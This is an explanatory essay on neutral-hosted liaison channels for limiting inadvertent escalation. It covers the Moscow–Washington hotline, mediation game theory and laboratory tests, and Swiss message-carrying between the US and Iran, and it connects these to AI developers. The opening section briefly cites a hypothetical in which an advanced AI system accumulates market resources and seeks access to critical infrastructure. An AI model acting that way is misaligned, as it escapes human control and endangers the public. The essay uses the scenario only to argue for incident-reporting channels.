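# Standing liaison channels hosted by neutral parties: how they limit escalation, and how AI developers could set one up

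## What a standing liaison channel is, and what a neutral host adds

A standing liaison channel is a line of communication that rival states, armies or companies keep open before, during and after a crisis. It has named staff who follow an agreed routine for sending, receiving and acknowledging messages. The channel can run directly between the sides or through a neutral host, which is a state, organisation or person outside the dispute that provides the place, the staff or the equipment. Most hosts cannot order either side to do anything.

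Interest in these channels has spread from diplomacy to AI. *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024) proposes a link between Washington and Beijing modeled on Cold War hotlines. In one of its scenarios, a laboratory in a third country has trained an advanced system that begins to accumulate resources on the world's stock markets and seek access to critical infrastructure. The two governments may have only minutes to respond. Companies like this laboratory, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models, are called frontier AI developers. They are rivals too, and they may need to warn one another of an accident without the embassies and treaties that states rely on.

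### Liaison and its neighbours

Liaison is easy to confuse with other ways third parties help rivals, such as mediation, arbitration and monitoring. A mediator proposes terms. Under the *1907 Convention for the Pacific Settlement of International Disputes*, the mediator reconciles opposing claims and calms resentment, and the work ends once either party or the mediator declares that the parties have not accepted the proposals. A liaison channel has no such end point because its host makes no proposals. An arbitrator decides the dispute, and states that go to arbitration agree in advance to comply with the award in good faith. A monitor watches how the parties behave and reports breaches. If one organisation handles both liaison and monitoring, each party has to wonder whether a remark to the liaison officer will appear in the monitor's report.

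Liaison is closest to what diplomats call good offices, which means helping rivals make contact or carrying their messages without proposing terms. A single trip by one envoy can count as good offices, but a standing channel requires someone to keep the staff and procedure in place between crises.

### The danger the channel addresses

Inadvertent escalation happens when a conflict grows because one side misreads an accident or a limited act as a deliberate or larger attack. In a hypothetical case, one state's naval drone loses its control signal at night and drifts across a strait towards a hostile state's main harbour. The harbour commander sees an unlit craft that does not answer the radio and orders a patrol boat to sink it. Officers on the other shore see their drone vanish and an enemy boat heading out to sea, so they send up aircraft to cover their own ships. The harbour's radar now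 shows aircraft approaching, minutes after what looked like an attack. Every commander has acted defensively, but the two states are close to a battle that neither wanted.

A message in the first few minutes, explaining that the drone was adrift and that its owners would not object to its sinking, might have stopped the sequence. Such a message is an incident notification, which tells another party about an event that affects it or that it could misread. But a state that really was attacking the harbour would send the same message. Game theorists call messages of this kind cheap talk, because a liar can send them as easily as an honest party and the receiver cannot verify them. A channel can fix delay by itself, but getting the receiver to believe the message is harder. Researchers use formal models of go-betweens to study when a third party can help with this.

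### The Moscow–Washington hotline, a channel without a host

A hotline is a dedicated link for urgent messages. The Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements* uses the word only for links between heads of state, but ministries and armed forces also have hotlines, and a host can run one. The original 1963 hotline had no host, so it is a useful baseline for judging what a host adds.

The hotline between Washington and Moscow came out of the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union nearly went to war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. *Nuclear Hotlines* (Miller, 2020) describes leaders bargaining through ordinary diplomatic channels, with some messages arriving many hours late. Ruhl recounts that the Soviet ambassador in Washington handed his telegrams to a runner and could only hope that the man went straight to the Western Union office. Proposals for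 a direct link had failed as early as 1958. After the crisis, the United States put the idea into a working paper in December 1962, Moscow accepted in April 1963, and the link opened on 30 August. President Kennedy (1963) presented it as a first step against war "by accident or miscalculation".

The founding document, the *Memorandum of Understanding Between the United States of America and the Union* (1963), mostly covers equipment and duties. Each government had to keep its end working continuously and deliver incoming messages promptly to its own leader. Text travelled by a telegraph cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio circuit through Tangier as backup. Moscow wrote in Russian and Washington in English, so each side gave the other four sets of teleprinter equipment for the alphabet it wrote in. The annex divided the cable rent section by section. The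 two governments only leased lines in the capitals along the route, so none of those capitals acted as a host.

For almost four years the line carried nothing of substance. *Hot Line*, a page on the private website The Liberty Incident, mentions only an annual exchange of New Year's greetings. On 5 June 1967, war broke out between Israel and its Arab neighbours. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, and President Lyndon Johnson exchanged twenty messages in six days, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. Most concerned a cease-fire. In *Message From President Johnson to Premier Kosygin*, sent on the second day, Johnson also denied a claim from Cairo that American carrier aircraft had joined the attacks on Egypt.

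That denial mattered two days later, when torpedoes hit the US Navy ship *Liberty* off the Egyptian coast. The Americans could not at first identify the attackers, and carrier aircraft set out towards Egypt to defend the ship. Anyone who believed Cairo's claim would have seen the aircraft as proof of it. The sequence, given here in Washington time, comes from declassified papers in the Jewish Virtual Library's *Lyndon Johnson Administration* and the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record* (1967).

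| Time, 8 June 1967 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9:11 | The Pentagon's command centre learns of the attack by telephone |
| 9:39 | The fleet commander authorises his pilots to use force, including destruction, to protect the ship |
| 10:15 | A State Department official tells the Soviet embassy that the aircraft are going only to investigate |
| 10:40 | The fleet commander recalls the strike aircraft |
| 10:45 | Word that Israeli forces attacked the ship by mistake reaches the Pentagon |
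| 11:17 | Johnson's hotline message leaves Washington; Moscow receives it at 11:24 |
| 12:20 | Kosygin replies that he has passed the message to Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser |

Walt Rostow, Johnson's special assistant, told the president that avoiding the misreading of military moves was "one reason the link was created". That is fair, and the exchange is one of the best-documented cases of a hotline working as intended. But ordinary diplomacy reached the Soviet embassy an hour before the hotline message reached Moscow. Johnson told Kosygin that the flight's only purpose was to investigate, although the pilots had set out with authority to fight, and the fleet commander had already called them back by the time Johnson sent the message. Kosygin could not check any of this through the hotline. He took the message as information and relayed it to Cairo, so the go-between was a government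 backing one side in the war.

People rather than equipment also caused most of the delays. The State Department's *Six Days of War, June 5–10, 1967* records that a message from Kosygin on 6 June took three minutes to come over the line, and a quick translation reached Johnson five minutes later. Johnson's reply was sent 38 minutes after he approved it.

On 10 June Kosygin used the same line to warn of a clash leading to "a grave catastrophe", and Johnson responded by moving the Sixth Fleet closer to Syria. For Miller the episode shows that a hotline only carries messages, and can calm or inflame a crisis depending on what the leaders say. He also describes the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which the two governments set up in 1987 as offices in each capital staffed around the clock. The centres exchanged information routinely and came to handle the notifications required by arms control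 treaties. The hotline also had staff and equipment, but it was meant for emergencies. Because the centres handled everyday messages, their staff were used to dealing with their counterparts.

### What a host can add

The hotline worked between two governments that recognised each other and could sign a document together. Many rivals cannot, because one may regard the other as a rebel province, an occupier or an illegal regime, and a joint signature would imply recognition. If there is a host, each side can make a separate arrangement with it and never sign anything with the other. For some rivals, being able to communicate without recognising each other is probably the main reason to have a host.

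A host can also keep a channel open after the two sides break off relations. Each side encoded its messages on the 1963 link, and the *Memorandum of Understanding Between the United States of America and the Union* routed the decoding tapes through the two embassies. If either government had expelled the other's diplomats, the tapes would have needed another route. A host with its own premises and staff in both places does not depend on the rivals' embassies.

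Confidentiality is a more mixed benefit. Leaders who would suffer politically for talking to an enemy can talk instead to a respectable neutral, who can keep the conversation private. But a host also adds to the number of people who know what was said. The 1907 Convention's recommended rules for commissions of inquiry, which investigate disputed facts, address this problem by closing the sittings and forbidding publication of the minutes without the parties' consent.

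Those rules also show how an outsider can produce a record that both sides trust. A clerk writes down a witness's evidence immediately and reads it back, the witness corrects and signs it, and a registry controlled by the commission keeps the archive. The hotline had no such procedure, and each government kept its own copies and made its own translations. Kosygin's reply about the *Liberty* referred to a "Liberty Type Ship", as if the name were a class of vessel, and an American official had to telephone the Soviet embassy to clear up the confusion. That mistake hurt nobody, but a similar one about a position or a time could be much more serious.

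Lastly, a host can find out what happened. A commission of inquiry under the 1907 convention hears both sides and reports the facts, leaving the parties free to decide what follows from them. But the states that drafted the convention recommended such inquiries only for disputes "involving neither honour nor vital interests", which leaves out many of the quarrels that lead to war. Fact-finding also moves a host closer to monitoring, because a finding about who fired first is hard to tell from an accusation.

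But relaying messages through a host takes time and can garble them, and the host has interests of its own. It may also have less influence than a powerful state. Miller describes the United States acting as "a sort of referee" between India and Pakistan in their crises of 1999 and 2002, with a president appealing personally for restraint. An appeal from a small neutral host would carry far less weight, although rivals may also have less reason to fear the host.

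### Good offices and protecting powers in law

Treaty law gives hosts limited support. The 1907 Convention commits its parties to seek good offices or mediation before resorting to arms, but only "as far as circumstances allow". Outsiders may offer help even during a war, and neither side may treat the offer as an unfriendly act, which is useful to a would-be host. But neither side has to accept, and the outsider's suggestions are not binding. Even accepting mediation does not delay mobilisation unless both sides agree that it should. The convention covers good offices and mediation together and describes only the mediator's task, so the distinction between them comes more from diplomatic usage than from the text.

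Article 8 comes closer to a hosted channel. Each side may choose a power to speak for it, and the two chosen powers then discuss the dispute while the rivals stop discussing it directly. This puts outsiders between the rivals, as a host does, but the arrangement begins only when a crisis does and lasts thirty days unless the parties agree otherwise.

The other legal basis is the protecting power, a state that represents another state's interests in a country with which that state has no diplomatic relations. When two states break off relations or one recalls its mission, Article 45 of the *1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations* lets the departing state entrust its embassy building, interests and citizens to a third state "acceptable to the receiving State" (the country where the embassy stands). Article 46 lets a state that has no mission in a country ask another state to act for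 it there temporarily, if the receiving country consents beforehand. Neither article mentions carrying political messages between the two governments, but the protecting power's embassy has the means to do so, because Article 27 gives it free communication with its capital and inviolable correspondence. The best-known example is Switzerland, which has relayed messages between the United States and Iran in this role. *Need a diplomatic messenger?* (Islas, 2025) places this work within a long Swiss tradition of trying to talk to all sides.

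Both conventions deal with states. Two AI developers that wanted a host would have to write equivalent terms into a contract or an association's rules, including one that lets a host offer help without giving offence.

### Acceptance and legitimacy

Parties sometimes accept a channel tacitly, which means they use or tolerate it without formally recognising it or agreeing to be bound by it. A government may denounce a boundary line and still send an officer to the meetings held beside it. Parties show tacit acceptance by attending meetings, answering the telephone and replying to questions. Miller quotes the strategist Thomas Schelling on a related idea, that enemies in a limited war might arrive at shared limits through tacit communication alone. Schelling saw no assurance that they would, and he urged keeping channels open for explicit talk. Tacit acceptance spares both sides an awkward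 signature, but it has a similar weakness, because either side can stop taking part without breaking a promise.

A host is legitimate if the parties believe that it may properly hold the role and will not use it against them. The law addresses this only at the start, by requiring in the Vienna Convention that a protecting power be acceptable to the receiving country. A host may later lose one side's confidence by repeating something it heard in private, even if its mandate is still valid. Another host may keep the confidence of both sides for years without any formal mandate.

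Four questions make it possible to compare one channel with another.

1. Who hosts it? The answer includes who pays, who employs the staff, and what the host itself stands to gain or lose from the dispute.
2. What did the parties accept, and in what form? A treaty, an exchange of letters, a verbal understanding and plain habit leave them with different obligations, and sometimes each party accepted something different.
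3. What passes through it? Some channels carry a leader's occasional letter, others daily notices of troop movements or requests to return a lost farmer. A few also carry evidence.
4. What happened under strain? Calm years say little about this. In the weeks of mounting pressure before the war of June 1967, as Miller points out, neither leader used the hotline at all. Ruhl gives a case from the receiving end: during the dispute over a Chinese balloon above the United States in 2023, Beijing simply ignored the crisis lines that the two countries already had.

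## When a go-between prevents escalation: a model, a laboratory test and crisis data

### When a message changes a decision

Suppose a missile from a neighbouring country destroys an empty radar station. The neighbour may have attacked on purpose or lost control of the missile during an exercise. The government that owns the station puts the probability of a deliberate attack at 0.4. (The numbers here are illustrative.) If it waits and the attack was deliberate, it loses 10, because the attacker can strike again. If it retaliates and the launch was an accident, it loses 5, because it has started a fight with a neighbour that meant no harm. It loses nothing in the other two cases.

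If *p* is the probability that the attack was deliberate, the expected loss is 10*p* from waiting and 5(1 − *p*) from retaliating. The two are equal when *p* is 1/3, and above that the government does better to retaliate. At 0.4 it retaliates, even though it thinks an accident is more likely than a deliberate attack.

Now add a channel. When the launch really was an accident, the neighbour gets a message through that says so 95 percent of the time. Let *a* be the probability that a real attacker sends the same message. By Bayes' rule, the government's belief in an attack after it reads the message is

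0.4*a* / (0.4*a* + 0.6 × 0.95).

If a real attacker claims an accident half the time, the government's belief that the incident was an attack is about 0.26, so it waits. It then retaliates after only one accident in twenty, instead of after all of them as it would without the channel. It also fails to retaliate after half of the real attacks, but its average loss falls from 3 to 2.15. If a real attacker always claims an accident, the belief is about 0.41 and the government retaliates, as it would without the channel. It switches from waiting to retaliating when *a* rises above about 0.71.

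So the channel's value depends mostly on what a liar would do, and a liar holds back only if lying is penalized or somebody can check. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025) proves a version of this for a model in which every type of sender gains when the receiver cooperates. Messages in that model carry no information if sending them has no downside, but they become partly informative if sending them hurts some types of sender even very slightly more than others.

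A neutral host can supply the check. Suppose an attacker always claims an accident, but the host's officers ask for the launch records and examine the wreckage before they pass the claim on. If they catch half of the false claims and never block a true one, the government is as well placed as if attackers lied only half the time. With these numbers, the host needs to catch only about three in ten false claims. If a more suspicious government starts from a probability of 0.6, the host has to catch nearly seven in ten.

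### Why a mediator without power can match an arbitrator

Many hosts cannot examine wreckage. Hörner, Morelli and Squintani (2015) asked in *Mediation and Peace* whether a go-between can reduce the chance of war if it has no information of its own, no money to offer and no power to enforce anything. Their go-between does more than a liaison host because it is a mediator and proposes terms. But the model isolates the effect of confidentiality, which a liaison host can also offer.

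Two players dispute a resource, and war destroys part of it. Each player is either strong or weak and knows only its own type. For their experiment in *Mediating Conflict in the Lab*, Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila (2020) set the resource's value at 100, of which 70 remains after a war. A strong player who fights a weak one takes all 70, while two players of equal strength get 35 each. Each player is equally likely to be strong or weak.

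A weak player is always willing to split the resource equally. A strong player who has learned nothing about the opponent expects 52.5 from war, the average of 70 and 35, and so refuses an offer of 50 and fights.

The mediator asks each player privately whether it is strong or weak. It then either proposes a division or withdraws, and withdrawal means war. Either player can also start a war by rejecting the proposal. The mediator announces its rules in advance. These rules give the highest chance of peace:

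| What the players report | What the mediator does |
|---|---|
| Both weak | Proposes 50–50 |
| One strong, one weak | Proposes 70–30 in favour of the strong player with probability 5/8, and 50–50 with probability 3/8 |
| Both strong | Proposes 50–50 with probability 1/2, and otherwise withdraws |

If the players report truthfully and accept every proposal, war happens only when both are strong and the mediator withdraws. The probability is 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8, so peace holds 87.5 percent of the time.

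A weak player gains nothing by claiming to be strong. If it tells the truth, it gets 50 against a weak opponent and an average of 37.5 against a strong one, or 43.75 overall. If it bluffs, it averages 62.5 against a weak opponent. Against a strong one, it gets 50 half the time and loses a war the other half, for an average of 25. The overall average is again 43.75. Without the threat of withdrawal, a weak player would do better by bluffing.

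A strong player must also be willing to accept 50 when the mediator proposes it. The player can't tell from the proposal whether the opponent is strong, because the mediator makes the same offer to some strong pairs and some unequal ones. Under the rules in the table, the opponent is strong with probability 4/7 and weak with probability 3/7. The expected value of fighting is therefore 4/7 × 35 + 3/7 × 70 = 50, so the player has no reason to refuse.

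An arbitrator with the power to enforce a decision could do this more simply, by awarding the strong player 62.5 in every unequal pair. The strong player would then know that its opponent was weak and would rather fight for 70, but the arbitrator would not allow it. The mediator cannot forbid fighting, so it offers the strong player 70 five times in eight and 50 three times in eight, which averages 62.5. Both players expect the same payoffs as under arbitration, and war is equally rare. Hörner and colleagues prove that this equivalence holds throughout their model. They present it as evidence in a long-running debate about whether international institutions matter only when powerful states back them.

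This result depends on confidentiality. If the players had announced their types to each other, a strong player would know when it faced a weak one and would never settle for 50. The only way left to discourage bluffing would be to let more pairs of strong players go to war. With the numbers above, the best rules that conceal nothing bring peace 80 percent of the time, compared with 87.5 percent with concealment. Mediators who help the parties talk but don't meet them separately, or don't keep what they hear confidential, do not achieve the same result. A liaison host that forwards every message word for word may be faster or more acceptable than a direct line, but it gives the parties no new reason to be honest.

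*When Is Mediated Communication Possible?* (2026) reports a related result, comparing mediation with public messages that all the players see at once. For some combinations of interests, public messages convey no information, whatever the players believed beforehand. For others, they can convey information, but only under stricter conditions than mediated messages require.

The 2015 model's findings have three limits. First, the mediator has to be willing to withdraw and let a war happen. If the players doubt that it will, mediation may do no better than direct talks. Hörner and colleagues argue that practising mediators recognise the value of being able to quit. Second, the benefit of mediation depends on what each side keeps secret. Fey and Ramsay (2010) found no advantage for mediation in a similar model where each side's secret is its own cost of fighting, not its strength. Third, concealment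 helps only when strong players are fairly common. If they are rare, a strong player offered 50 will guess that the opponent is weak and fight anyway.

The secret in the missile example, whether the launch was deliberate, is not quite either of these, but it resembles strength in that it changes what the other side should expect if it holds back. The model therefore gives some reason to expect that confidentiality helps with incidents, but does not prove that it does.

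### The laboratory test

Casella and colleagues had 144 people, most of them undergraduates, play this game at Columbia University. Each of the twelve sessions had twelve players, with either half or one third of them strong on average. In every round the computer paired the players anonymously and gave each a type at random. Each player could report being strong or weak, or stay silent. In the direct version the players sent these messages to each other, and then each demanded 30, 50 or 70 or walked out. In the mediated version they sent the messages to a computer that followed the best rules from the theory, which everyone could see on a screen throughout. In another version a third participant played the mediator with no fixed rules. Participants earned $28 on average.

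| | Direct messages | Human mediator | Computer mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Half the players strong** | | | |
| Weak players who admitted weakness | 31% | 38% | 57% |
| Rounds that ended in peace | 57% | 50% | 55% |
| **One third of the players strong** | | | |
| Weak players who admitted weakness | 30% | 49% | 64% |
| Rounds that ended in peace | 49% | 40% | 46% |

The results supported half of the theory. Weak players were about twice as likely to admit weakness to the computer as to their opponent. But peace was no more common with the computer than without it, and the rate of peace was far below the 87.5 and 77.8 percent that the theory allows in the two settings.

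Weak players' lies explain part of the shortfall, because every false claim of strength made the computer withdraw more often. The other large cause, when half the players were strong, was that honest strong players rejected more than a third of the 50–50 splits the computer offered them. The theoretical result depends on them accepting, but they are exactly indifferent between accepting and fighting when nobody lies. Casella and colleagues prove that whenever the rules rely on concealment, any amount of lying makes fighting the better choice. If one weak player in ten claims to be strong, for example, a strong player offered 50 can expect about 50.3 from fighting. Strong players in the experiment accepted more equal splits than this predicts.

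When only one third of the players were strong, the rules concealed nothing and this problem did not arise. Instead, many strong players claimed to be weak and then rejected what the computer proposed. They lost nothing by this, because a strong player can get 70 from a weak opponent either by agreement or by war. The paper suggests that they may have wanted to decide when a conflict began instead of leaving that to the computer.

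In both settings, more than 90 percent of players in the strong role and 64 percent of those in the weak role came within 5 percent of the best payoff they could get. So errors that barely reduced each player's payoff made peace much less common. The paper proposes changing the rules so that honest reporting and acceptance are clearly better than the alternatives, rather than equally good.

The human mediators did worst, with about eight fewer peaceful rounds per hundred than when players messaged each other directly. They had no training, and they could not earn a reputation because the pairings changed every round. They were also too keen on peace, and when both players claimed to be strong, they withdrew less often than the theory recommends, especially when strong players were rare. This made bluffing safer.

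The experiment is weak evidence about how generals would behave, because its subjects were students playing for a few dollars. It is better evidence about the mechanism, because mediation did not produce more peace even in a simplified game with the rules posted on the wall. Mediation did make players more candid, which matters for an incident channel because its first task is to get someone to admit that something has gone wrong. Casella and colleagues summarise a similar experiment by Blume and others (2019), in which mediation also made people more truthful and moderately improved payoffs.

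Another argument for concealment concerns whether states arm before a crisis. Meirowitz and others (2019) used the same model of conflict to study how each way of settling disputes affects the incentive to arm. They found that every arrangement encouraged arming and, eventually, more conflict, except mediation that conceals the opponent's strength. Casella and colleagues urge caution about this conclusion because concealment was the feature that failed in their laboratory test.

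### Would anyone believe the host?

So far the mediator has known only what the players told it. In practice a host often has its own information, from diplomats, intelligence or inspections, but the parties may not believe what it says. Kydd (2002), in *Which Side Are You On?*, a working paper published as a journal article in 2003, argues that a mediator who wants only peace will not be believed.

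In his model, one side is content with the present situation but unsure whether its rival is willing to fight to change it. The contented side must decide how much to concede, and a mediator with some information about the rival's resolve can advise it. If the mediator says the rival will fight, the contented side concedes more and war becomes less likely. Saying the rival is bluffing has the opposite effect. A mediator who cares only about avoiding war will therefore always say the rival will fight, even if it is bluffing. The contented side knows this, so it ignores the warning.

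The same problem arises in the missile example. A host that wants only to prevent retaliation will report an accident every time. Its report then carries no information, so the government keeps its estimate of 0.4 and retaliates.

Kydd concludes that the mediator has to be somewhat biased towards the side it is advising. Such a mediator wants that side to do well and would encourage it to stand firm if the rival were bluffing, so its advice to give way is credible. Too much bias also destroys credibility, because the mediator would then recommend large demands at any risk. His two main cases are the Falklands war of 1982 and the Kosovo war of 1999. Before the fighting over the Falklands, the American secretary of state, Alexander Haig, sent an envoy to tell Argentina's ruler, General Galtieri, that Britain would fight. Galtieri replied, "Why are you telling me this? The British won't fight."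 Haig was right, but he sympathised with Britain and would have had reason to give the same warning even if it were false. In 1999 Viktor Chernomyrdin, the envoy of Serbia's friend Russia, warned the Serbian leader, Slobodan Milosevic, to take the threat of a NATO ground invasion seriously, and Milosevic gave way.

Two cases that differ in many other respects cannot establish the theory. By June 1999 NATO had been bombing Serbia for weeks, which gave Milosevic other evidence of its resolve. But the June 1967 hotline exchange fits the pattern. Kosygin passed Johnson's assurance about the American aircraft on to Cairo, and as Egypt's backer he had little reason to reassure the Egyptians falsely.

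Kydd argues that a side may accept a mediator who favours its opponent because refusing can look like an attempt to hide weakness. If people generally read refusals this way, even a side that is bluffing will accept the mediator and hope for a favourable report. The arrangement breaks down if people instead read a refusal as a sign of strength.

He also finds that a believable mediator can do harm. A nervous government that was about to make a large concession may hear from a friendly mediator it trusts that its rival is probably bluffing. It then concedes less, which makes war more likely. Mediation helps when a government is overconfident and would otherwise concede little or nothing.

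Kydd argues that a go-between cannot get the truth from the parties, because anyone who would bluff to an opponent would also bluff to a mediator who passes the claim on. This objection holds for a host that only relays messages, so it does not contradict the 2015 model by Hörner and colleagues, in which the mediator conceals some of what it hears and sometimes punishes claims of strength by withdrawing. The laboratory result suggests that a host with better rules than simple relaying can at least partly overcome this problem.

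*Asymmetric Information, Mediation, and Conflict Management* (Rauchhaus 2006) is the main reply to the argument about bias. Kydd's neutral mediator is unusual in not caring at all about the terms of the settlement. Rauchhaus allows for third parties who care about both peace and the terms, and calls a mediator impartial if its preferred outcome lies between the settlements under discussion. Because such a mediator cares which deal is reached, it has a reason to be accurate that Kydd's lacks. In this model, impartial mediators generally do better than biased ones.

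Rauchhaus also tested the claim on a large set of past disputes. Researchers had rated each third party's bias on a five-point scale, based on factors such as military or economic aid, public statements and past relations with the two sides. Impartial mediators again generally did better. Mediation aimed at what the parties did not know about each other was highly effective, and mediation outperformed other kinds of intervention, including coercion.

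Later work suggests that both sides of this dispute were partly right. Rauchhaus notes that Kydd himself argued in a 2006 article that reputation and repeated dealings might explain why impartial mediators can be effective. Crescenzi, Kadera and colleagues accept Kydd's point that bias makes a mediator more credible, and add other sources of credibility. Democratic governments, for example, risk embarrassment at home if they deceive the parties, because a free press is more likely to find out. Mediators are more credible when they have something to lose by giving false reassurance. A biased mediator may harm a friend, while an impartial one may lose its reputation and any future role. A standing host has more to lose in this way than an envoy who makes a single trip, because it will deal with the same parties again.

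### What crisis data can and cannot tell

Mediation is common enough to study statistically. According to International Crisis Behavior project figures cited by Hörner and colleagues, third parties mediated 30 percent of international crises between 1918 and 2001, and 46 percent of those between 1990 and 2001. In another count, quoted by Casella and colleagues, the share was almost two thirds for 1990 to 1996. Single states made up less than a third of the mediators, so a host without its own army is not unusual.

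Mediators do not enter crises at random, which can distort a simple comparison of crises with and without them. Imagine 100 crises, half of them mild and half severe. Without mediation, 80 percent of the mild ones and 30 percent of the severe ones end peacefully. A mediator raises either rate by ten percentage points, but mediators go to 40 of the severe crises and only 10 of the mild ones. Of the 50 mediated crises, 25 then end peacefully, compared with 35 of the 50 unmediated ones. Mediation would therefore appear to lower the rate of peaceful endings by 20 percentage points, although it raised the rate in both kinds of crisis.

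The bias can also make mediators look more effective than they are. Governments that agree to a mediator may already want to settle, in which case the mediator gets credit for a peace that was coming anyway. Kydd, however, expects mediators to appear mostly in stubborn disputes, because a side that is ready to make large concessions settles without one. Rauchhaus ran into the selection problem with international courts. Disputes that went to court were more likely to end in a settlement but also more likely to involve fighting. One explanation he offers is that governments go to court as a last resort, when war is already close. His data divide each dispute into phases, which makes it easier to see whether an intervention came before or after the violence changed, but this does not explain why a mediator went to one dispute and not another.

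Researchers also disagree about how forceful a third party should be. *Mediating International Conflicts* looks at mediation attempts between 1945 and 1995 and argues that directive strategies work better than non-directive ones, as they do in labour disputes. Rauchhaus instead distinguishes "heavy" mediation, such as drafting and promoting peace plans, from "light" mediation, which includes good offices, help in stating the issues, and conciliation. In conciliation, the third party exchanges and verifies information, examines the dispute and tries to define the terms of a settlement. A liaison host does less than a conciliator but still belongs in the light category, so Rauchhaus's favourable results for mediation that supplies information are more relevant here than the finding on directive strategies. Forceful mediators usually need money or threats, and parties may accept them only when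 a deal is within reach, which could explain some of the apparent advantage of directive strategies. Rohner (2022), in *Mediation, Military and Money*, counts several hundred books and articles on peace agreements and outside intervention, and his review covers military and economic measures as well as mediation.

Data of this kind can also miss the best results of standing channels, because it covers only disputes that have begun. If an officer phones a host at midnight to explain a stray missile and hears by one o'clock that the other side will not respond, there may be no dispute to record. The data would still include every crisis that the channel failed to stop. Evidence about these channels therefore has to come largely from the histories of particular ones, where letters, meeting records and the memories of the people involved show what passed through them.

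## Switzerland between the United States and Iran, 1980 to 2026

Switzerland has carried messages between the United States and Iran since 1980, through several crises and two wars. It says almost nothing about this work, but American and Iranian officials have described some of the exchanges, and their accounts do not always match.

### A mandate from one side

In November 1979 Iranian students stormed the American embassy in Tehran. Fifty-two Americans spent 444 days as hostages, and the United States broke off relations with Iran in April 1980. Accounts differ on who first suggested a Swiss role. Euronews (2026) reports that the United States asked Switzerland for help in the month of the attack, while Swissinfo's *Debate flares over Swiss protecting power mandate in Iran* (2026) says Switzerland offered its services a year later. Either is possible. The Swiss Federal Department of Foreign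 Affairs (FDFA) can volunteer for such a role or answer a request if everyone involved agrees, according to its *Switzerland represents US interests in Iran since 1980*. The Swiss Embassy in Tehran dates its service as protecting power from 21 May 1980.

The work has two parts. The embassy's Foreign Interests Section provides consular services to American citizens who live in Iran or travel there. Senior diplomats also carry messages between the two governments. The balance between the two parts shifts with the politics. Markus Leitner, the ambassador in January 2020, said that the mandate had grown after the United States left the Iran nuclear agreement in 2018 and was taking up to half of his working time, according to Swissinfo's *Who is Trump’s Swiss postman in Tehran?*

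Only the United States gave Switzerland this mandate. Pakistan is Iran's protecting power in Washington (Welti 2026, *Switzerland's former ambassador to Iran*). Iran consented to the Swiss role and sends its own messages through the same channel, but Switzerland formally represents Iran's adversary.

### From Washington to Tehran and back

*Swiss Back Channel Helped Defuse U.S.-Iran Crisis* (Hinshaw, Parkinson and Faucon, Wall Street Journal, 2020) gives the most detailed public account of the route. A secure Swiss government network links the country's embassies in Washington and Tehran with the foreign ministry in Bern. An American message arrives on an encrypted fax machine in a sealed room of the Tehran embassy, and only the most senior officials have key cards for the equipment. A Swiss diplomat then takes the message by hand to the Iranian foreign ministry. To reply, Iran calls in the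 Swiss, who send the answer to Washington.

Hand delivery makes the Swiss channel slower than the Moscow–Washington hotline, but it lets the messenger see how the recipient reacts. In January 2020, an American official could tell reporters that the Iranian foreign minister had lost his temper over a message.

Using a neutral country's network also lets two governments exchange encrypted messages without sharing their cipher systems, which neither likes to do. *US government uses Swiss diplomatic network to communicate with Iran* (2020) explains that they would have to use the same algorithms to encrypt a direct link. With a Swiss network, both must instead trust Swiss equipment. Trusting it became harder in February 2020, when American and German news outlets revealed that the CIA and German foreign intelligence had taken over the Swiss cipher-machine maker Crypto AG in 1970. Ownership gave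 them easier access to the encrypted messages of more than 100 countries, and the CIA kept the company until 2018. The Swiss government received secure versions of the machines, but in November 2020 the broadcaster SRF reported that a competitor, Omnisec, had sold weaker devices even to Swiss federal agencies.

It is unknown whether any of this affected the Tehran link, but Iran kept using it. In April 2024, around the time of Iran's attack on Israel, the chief of staff of Iran's armed forces said on state television that Iran had sent Washington a warning through the Swiss embassy. He said American bases would not be secure if the United States cooperated with Israel's next moves. An American official told AFP, in a report carried by The Local, that Washington had sent "a series of direct communications" through the same channel before the attack.

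Philippe Welti, the former ambassador, told Swissinfo that for a messenger to succeed, the line must work at every hour and be completely confidential, and the messenger must add nothing of his own. Practice seems a little looser. The Swiss occasionally add contextual explanation to an American message, according to Swissinfo's *‘Crown jewel’ or diplomatic relic?*, though it is unclear what this involves. Hinshaw and colleagues also found that the ambassador regularly visited Washington for closed sessions with Pentagon, State Department and intelligence officials who wanted his knowledge of Iranian politics. On Kydd's argument, a slight lean towards Washington might make the Swiss more believable there. Iran could reasonably see such visits as help for an enemy, but it has apparently decided that the channel is worth having anyway.

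### January 2020

On 3 January 2020 an American strike in Baghdad killed Qassem Soleimani, commander of the Quds Force, the arm of Iran's Revolutionary Guards that operates abroad. *Seven days in January*, by Baker, Bergman and colleagues, ranks the episode as the most perilous of President Trump's first three years. While Trump and Iran's foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif, threatened and mocked each other on Twitter, their governments exchanged messages through the Swiss.

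| Date | In public | Through the Swiss |
|---|---|---|
| 3 January | Iran promises revenge and protests against "state terrorism" | Washington asks Tehran not to escalate; Zarif answers angrily |
| 4 January | Trump says that he has picked 52 targets in Iran | No message on record |
| 5 January | Zarif compares Trump's threat to the barbarian raids of the past | Zarif sends a more restrained message |
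| 8 January | Iran fires missiles at two bases in Iraq that house American troops | Iran tells Washington that its retaliation is over |

Accounts of the first day disagree about who delivered the American message. Hinshaw and colleagues write that Leitner handed it to Zarif early on Friday morning. The Jerusalem Post's *Swiss deliver US message to Iran over Soleimani killing* reports that the Swiss ministry told Reuters its chargé d'affaires, a more junior diplomat, heard Iran's position and "in turn delivered the message". In *FM spox*, Iran's foreign ministry also said it had summoned a chargé d'affaires to receive a protest. Hours later it called the envoy back to collect a "proper" answer, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran summons Swiss envoy again to answer US message*.

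In the Swiss version, Iran received the American message at a meeting that it presented to the public as a protest. A summons lets a government send for the messenger without appearing to negotiate. Something similar may have happened on Sunday 5 January, when Iran summoned the Swiss envoy over Trump's threats. The Swiss ministry confirmed to Swissinfo that a meeting had taken place under the mandate, and Hinshaw and colleagues date Zarif's more restrained message to the same day.

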